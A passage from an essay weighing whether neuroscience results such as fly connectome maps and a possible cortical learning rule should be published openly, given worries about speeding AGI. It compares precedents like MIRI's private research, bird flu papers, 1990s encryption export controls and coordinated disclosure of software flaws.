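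This was close to a pure case of Bostrom's attention hazard, although a harmless one. A laboratory worried about a dataset could therefore reduce the risk somewhat without hiding the data, by publishing it quietly and not advertising it as a route to better AI. That would probably keep hobbyists away for a while, but it would do much less to stop an AI company whose neuroscientists read the specialist literature anyway.

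#### Whether the games showed any gain in AI

The games showed no gain in AI capability. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind them and found that most of those he could check did not form a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of a demonstration with *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music, said it was overtrained on one song and did not work on others. The demonstration also made little use of what the fly was supposed to see. In other projects, people trained a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring or retrained the connections themselves, and Mineault thought the connectome was "beside the point" in those cases. Years earlier, ordinary AI systems had learned to play video games well.

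More serious experiments followed within weeks. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, built a network with the male fly's 25.6 million links between neurons. They kept the pattern of links fixed and trained the strength of each one. They also trained scrambled versions in which every neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links.

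The first task was to add two whole numbers with a total of at most 100. On sums absent from training, networks with the fly wiring were right 92.8% of the time on average, and those with the scrambled wiring 67.9%. In the second task, the network received signals representing touches on a fly's legs and had to describe them in sentences using a 100-word vocabulary. The test used pairs of scenes with the same two events in opposite orders. A network passed if it rated both correct matches of scene and description above both incorrect ones, which would happen about 17% of the time with random ratings. The fly wiring passed 61.6% of the time and the scrambled wiring 44.2%.

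This is better evidence than the games provided that fly wiring can help with tasks unlike a fly's own. But the tasks are tiny by the standards of current AI, and the study mostly compared the fly network with damaged versions of itself. The only conventional design it tested, a densely connected network with about the same number of adjustable weights, passed the language test only 8.7% of the time. That network was a weak comparison because it had about 5,000 units, against the fly network's 166,700. The study also didn't test a transformer, the design behind most language models.

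The result also suggests how a data hazard might turn into an idea hazard. About 30% of the links in the fly's brain are between neurons that connect to each other in both directions, compared with about 0.5% in the scrambled networks. Cho and colleagues do not know whether this difference explains the fly's advantage, and propose testing scrambled networks that keep the fly's share of two-way links. If two-way links do explain the advantage, an engineer could use the principle without downloading the map.

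Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes a network with fly wiring that learned to recognise colours and shapes and to distinguish between numbers of objects. It outperformed randomised designs that used similarly little wiring. Popular AI mentions another study that found no consistent advantage for fly wiring at hashing, the task of turning data into short codes. So far, the open map has given AI researchers something interesting to test, but none of these results would help a company build a stronger product.

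### The case for open maps

In their proposal for IFP, Marblestone and Payne call an open connectome a public good. Drug companies are not mapping circuits, and no single company could collect most of the profit from a map useful to the whole field. Many of the expected benefits are medical. Jain and Lichtman, for example, hope that AI will find "fingerprints" of psychiatric and neurological diseases in brain maps. Researchers would need to compare many brains to find such patterns, which they could not do if each laboratory kept its maps to itself.

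Restricting access to data can slow research, as happened with the human genome. The public genome project released its data daily, while the company Celera restricted the use of genes it had sequenced first. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that Celera's genes led to about 20 to 30% less subsequent research and product development than comparable public ones. The difference persisted for years, although Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most. Restricting access to a brain map could slow research in a similar way, even if its makers meant to open it later.

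Openly published brain maps also matter to people who want to use the brain to make AI safer, few of whom could afford to make their own. If laboratories sold access instead, AI companies could pay for it more easily than an independent researcher studying the circuits behind kindness could.

Bostrom also argues that secrecy in general deserves suspicion, because rules restricting information have often served the people who made them. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that access to classified information is the chief source of many insiders' power. A company that made a discovery about the cortex would have commercial reasons to call it too dangerous to share.

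These arguments are strong for images and maps, which have many uses and are of little help to AI developers. They are weaker for an account of how the cortex learns. Such an account would also have medical value, but doctors could wait a few years for it and still have the maps, cell atlases and drug targets that most patients would benefit from first.

### The case for holding some things back

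Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree about whether even the maps should be public. Asked about the five-brain project, Benson-Tilsen said that publishing a connectome would probably make it significantly easier to build a partial brain emulation, which would be bad. Byrnes, who helped get the proposal written, replied that a full map would add little to the tens of thousands of papers already published on the mouse cortex. Byrnes's argument is stronger for a single map, but Benson-Tilsen's worry becomes more reasonable if cheap tools lead to hundreds of maps.

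They agree much more about the cortex's learning algorithm. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes hoped that people would reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner. He does not seem to have published a list of what he holds back, but what he publishes fits his test of whether people need a discovery to build AGI, since he writes at length about rewards and drives, which he thinks they do not need.

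Holding back the reasons for a belief makes the belief harder to check. In one online discussion of brain-like AGI, a reader doubted a researcher's claim that such systems would improve suddenly once someone found the right algorithm. The reader thought sharing the reasoning would be an information hazard, so they asked the researcher to reconsider it in private, which meant nobody else could notice if the researcher was wrong.

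#### Stigma

Benson-Tilsen wants to preserve what he calls the security through obscurity of human brain algorithms. Nobody can stop people thinking about how intelligence works, but he thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could make them afraid to share their ideas and guilty about working on them. He expects this to last long enough to delay AGI significantly, though not forever.

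Byrnes thinks such a norm is extraordinarily unlikely. People have warned about dangerous AI since Alan Turing's time, but Byrnes thinks almost nobody cared until superintelligence seemed close. He also expects that researchers who sincerely describe their dangerous work as safety research would escape the stigma.

Norms against publishing can work for a time when a field is small and its members fear the same thing, as when physicists kept quiet about fission. But when Leo Szilard asked for that silence early in 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring. Most of the other physicists agreed only after war began. Neuroscientists have no comparable reason to agree, because few of them think their work endangers anyone. Stigma would also have the most effect on people who care what AI safety researchers think of them, and they are probably not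 the people most likely to misuse a discovery.

Some alignment researchers make a related objection to strict secrecy. People who work on AI capabilities share and build on one another's results, while safety researchers who hide their ideas get less criticism and train fewer newcomers. If only safety researchers kept their work secret, the gap between capabilities and safety could therefore widen, although the secrecy was meant to close it.

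#### A closed project

Secrecy inside a single emulation project requires nothing of other scientists, but the project's size and staffing make leaks likely. In discussing military research, Bostrom also speculates that secrets may leak faster as a leader gets further ahead, since there is more for others to copy. If so, a successful closed project would be most prone to leaks when its results were most dangerous.

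Secrecy is much easier for a small group with one finding. Suppose each person who knows it has a 2% chance per year of giving it away. If three people know, it has about an 89% chance (0.98^6) of staying secret for two years. If 150 people know, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of staying secret for five years.

#### Judging each case

The remaining position is that researchers should decide case by case. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking how potent the information is and, if so, how soon others would discover it anyway. If others already have it or soon will, controlling how people use it makes more sense than hiding it.

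By these tests, it was right to publish the male fly map, since it has little potency for AI. A map of the human hypothalamus would probably pass too. A tested account of how the cortex corrects its mistakes would be potent, and it would then be difficult to judge how much time withholding it would gain. Withholding it would gain a few months at most if six laboratories were close to the same answer, but it might gain years if the discovery came from an experiment that nobody else had thought of.

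The weakness of this approach is that the discoverer has to judge both things, usually with a career at stake. Being first matters in science, so a scientist who expects rivals to publish soon has a strong incentive to decide that secrecy is pointless. An outside reviewer would have less to gain, but consulting one means telling another person about the discovery.

### What other fields have tried

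Existing rules for neuroscience mostly favour openness. Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to plan how they will share their data. It accepts ethical, legal and technical reasons for limiting sharing, such as protecting participants' privacy, but does not list concern about speeding up AI as an example. However, the policy covers data, which is mostly the safest part of the research to share. It does not require anyone to share laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses or plans for future research, so a scientist could publish every recording and still withhold a theory of what the recordings mean.

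#### Dangerous biology

The United States has a separate system for overseeing biological research that could help someone cause an epidemic or make a weapon. A 2012 federal policy required reviews of seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. A 2024 policy covered many more, and an executive order in May 2025 called for another replacement. These policies hardly apply to neuroscience. A neuroscientist who uses botulinum toxin to block nerve signals might need a review, but the reason would be the danger of the toxin rather than what the experiment revealed about the brain.

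Biologists have also learned how hard it is to withhold a result once they have it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each led a team that made bird flu viruses able to spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals considering the teams' papers to leave out the details. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full that year. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal.

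A review before the work begins avoids some of this trouble. Biologists can list the viruses that should trigger a review. Neuroscientists would have to list questions instead, such as what determines which synapses in the cortex change, but thousands of harmless memory studies touch on that question. A list narrow enough to be practical might cover only projects that both look for a learning rule in the cortex and test it in an AI system.

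#### MIRI's private research

The closest precedent within AI safety is a policy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. One aim was to let researchers think freely, without first asking whether each idea would be safe to publish.

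In December 2020 MIRI said this research had largely failed. Because MIRI had published so little, outsiders could not tell whether the policy had kept anything useful from AI companies, or whether criticism might have improved the work or ended it sooner. Over the same two years, OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3. Secrecy at one small institute did not hold back the field, though MIRI had never claimed it would.

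#### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have also tried to control algorithms by law. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Byrnes says that these controls were completely ineffective and that the courts struck them down as unconstitutional, but both claims are too strong.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the court withdrew that decision a few months later so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. In April 2000, another appeals court held that the US constitution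 protects source code as speech, but it sent the case before it back to a lower court without deciding whether the rules were lawful. In a third case, a judge in Washington had sided with the government.

The controls failed to stop individuals. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned the pages in Europe. But large companies mostly complied and sold weaker versions of their software to foreign customers for years.

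An American law against publishing a learning rule would face the same constitutional objection, and probably a stronger one, because a scientific paper is more obviously speech than a program is. The government could more easily attach conditions to its grants or classify a project from the start. The encryption case also suggests that a law can restrain a big company with assets to lose, while stigma mostly restrains individuals who care what their colleagues think.

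#### Flaws in software

Computer security researchers often withhold a discovery for a limited time. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that looks up a website's numerical address from its name. Attackers could have used the flaw to send people to fake sites. He secretly told a small group of software makers, who released fixes together that July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate publicly about the details for about another month, but the details came out within two weeks.

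The secret lasted long enough for the software makers to prepare, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The makers knew how to fix the flaw, few people had to keep quiet, and the secret had to last only until users had installed the fix.

Someone who discovered the cortex's learning rule would have no such repair to wait for. Delaying publication would help only if alignment researchers used the time to study how systems with that rule behave, so some of them would have to know the rule. The discoverer could tell a small group of them first and agree on a publication date, as Kaminsky did with the software makers. Nobody has set up such a group for neuroscience, and it is unclear who would choose its members or what they could achieve in six months.

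### Who would comply

Any limit would have to work across many countries, because the relevant skills are widely spread. Brain simulations have been run in China and Japan, and British and American researchers made the fly map. A rule in one country would not bind the others, and governments hoping for an advantage in AI might welcome the work that cautious countries had stopped.

Small laboratories are also hard to oversee. A whole-brain map needs expensive microscopes and a large staff, so a funder can set conditions on it. An experiment that reveals a learning rule may need only a few animals and a modest grant, and the analysis may need only public data and a computer. Governments can therefore control maps more easily than the more dangerous discoveries that might follow.

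Private companies already publish little about what they might sell. Flourish, which hopes to find the brain's core algorithm, would have no reason to announce a success before it had a product. If universities adopted limits and companies did not, the public would learn less about the brain while the people most likely to use that knowledge to build powerful AI continued their research.

That objection leaves out how much the companies depend on public research. Suppose universities make 80 of every 100 useful discoveries about how brains learn, and one company makes the other 20. The company can use all 100 if the universities publish everything, but only its own 20 if they publish nothing. Withholding university research would slow the company a great deal, although it would also leave each university with only its own results and keep most of the discoveries from doctors. In practice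 the company would recover part of the loss by hiring the scientists who made the discoveries, as AI companies have long done with university researchers.

Complete silence is unrealistic, but individual researchers can take smaller steps without waiting for a treaty. A team that found signs of a new learning rule could publish the biology and leave out the code that makes it work in an artificial network. It could avoid testing the rule on standard AI problems, where a good score would attract AI companies' attention. It could also ask a colleague who understands AI to read the paper before publication. Engineers could work out the missing parts, so these steps would probably delay the rule's use in AI by months rather than years. They would do almost no harm to medicine, since patients do not benefit from a faster way to train neural networks.
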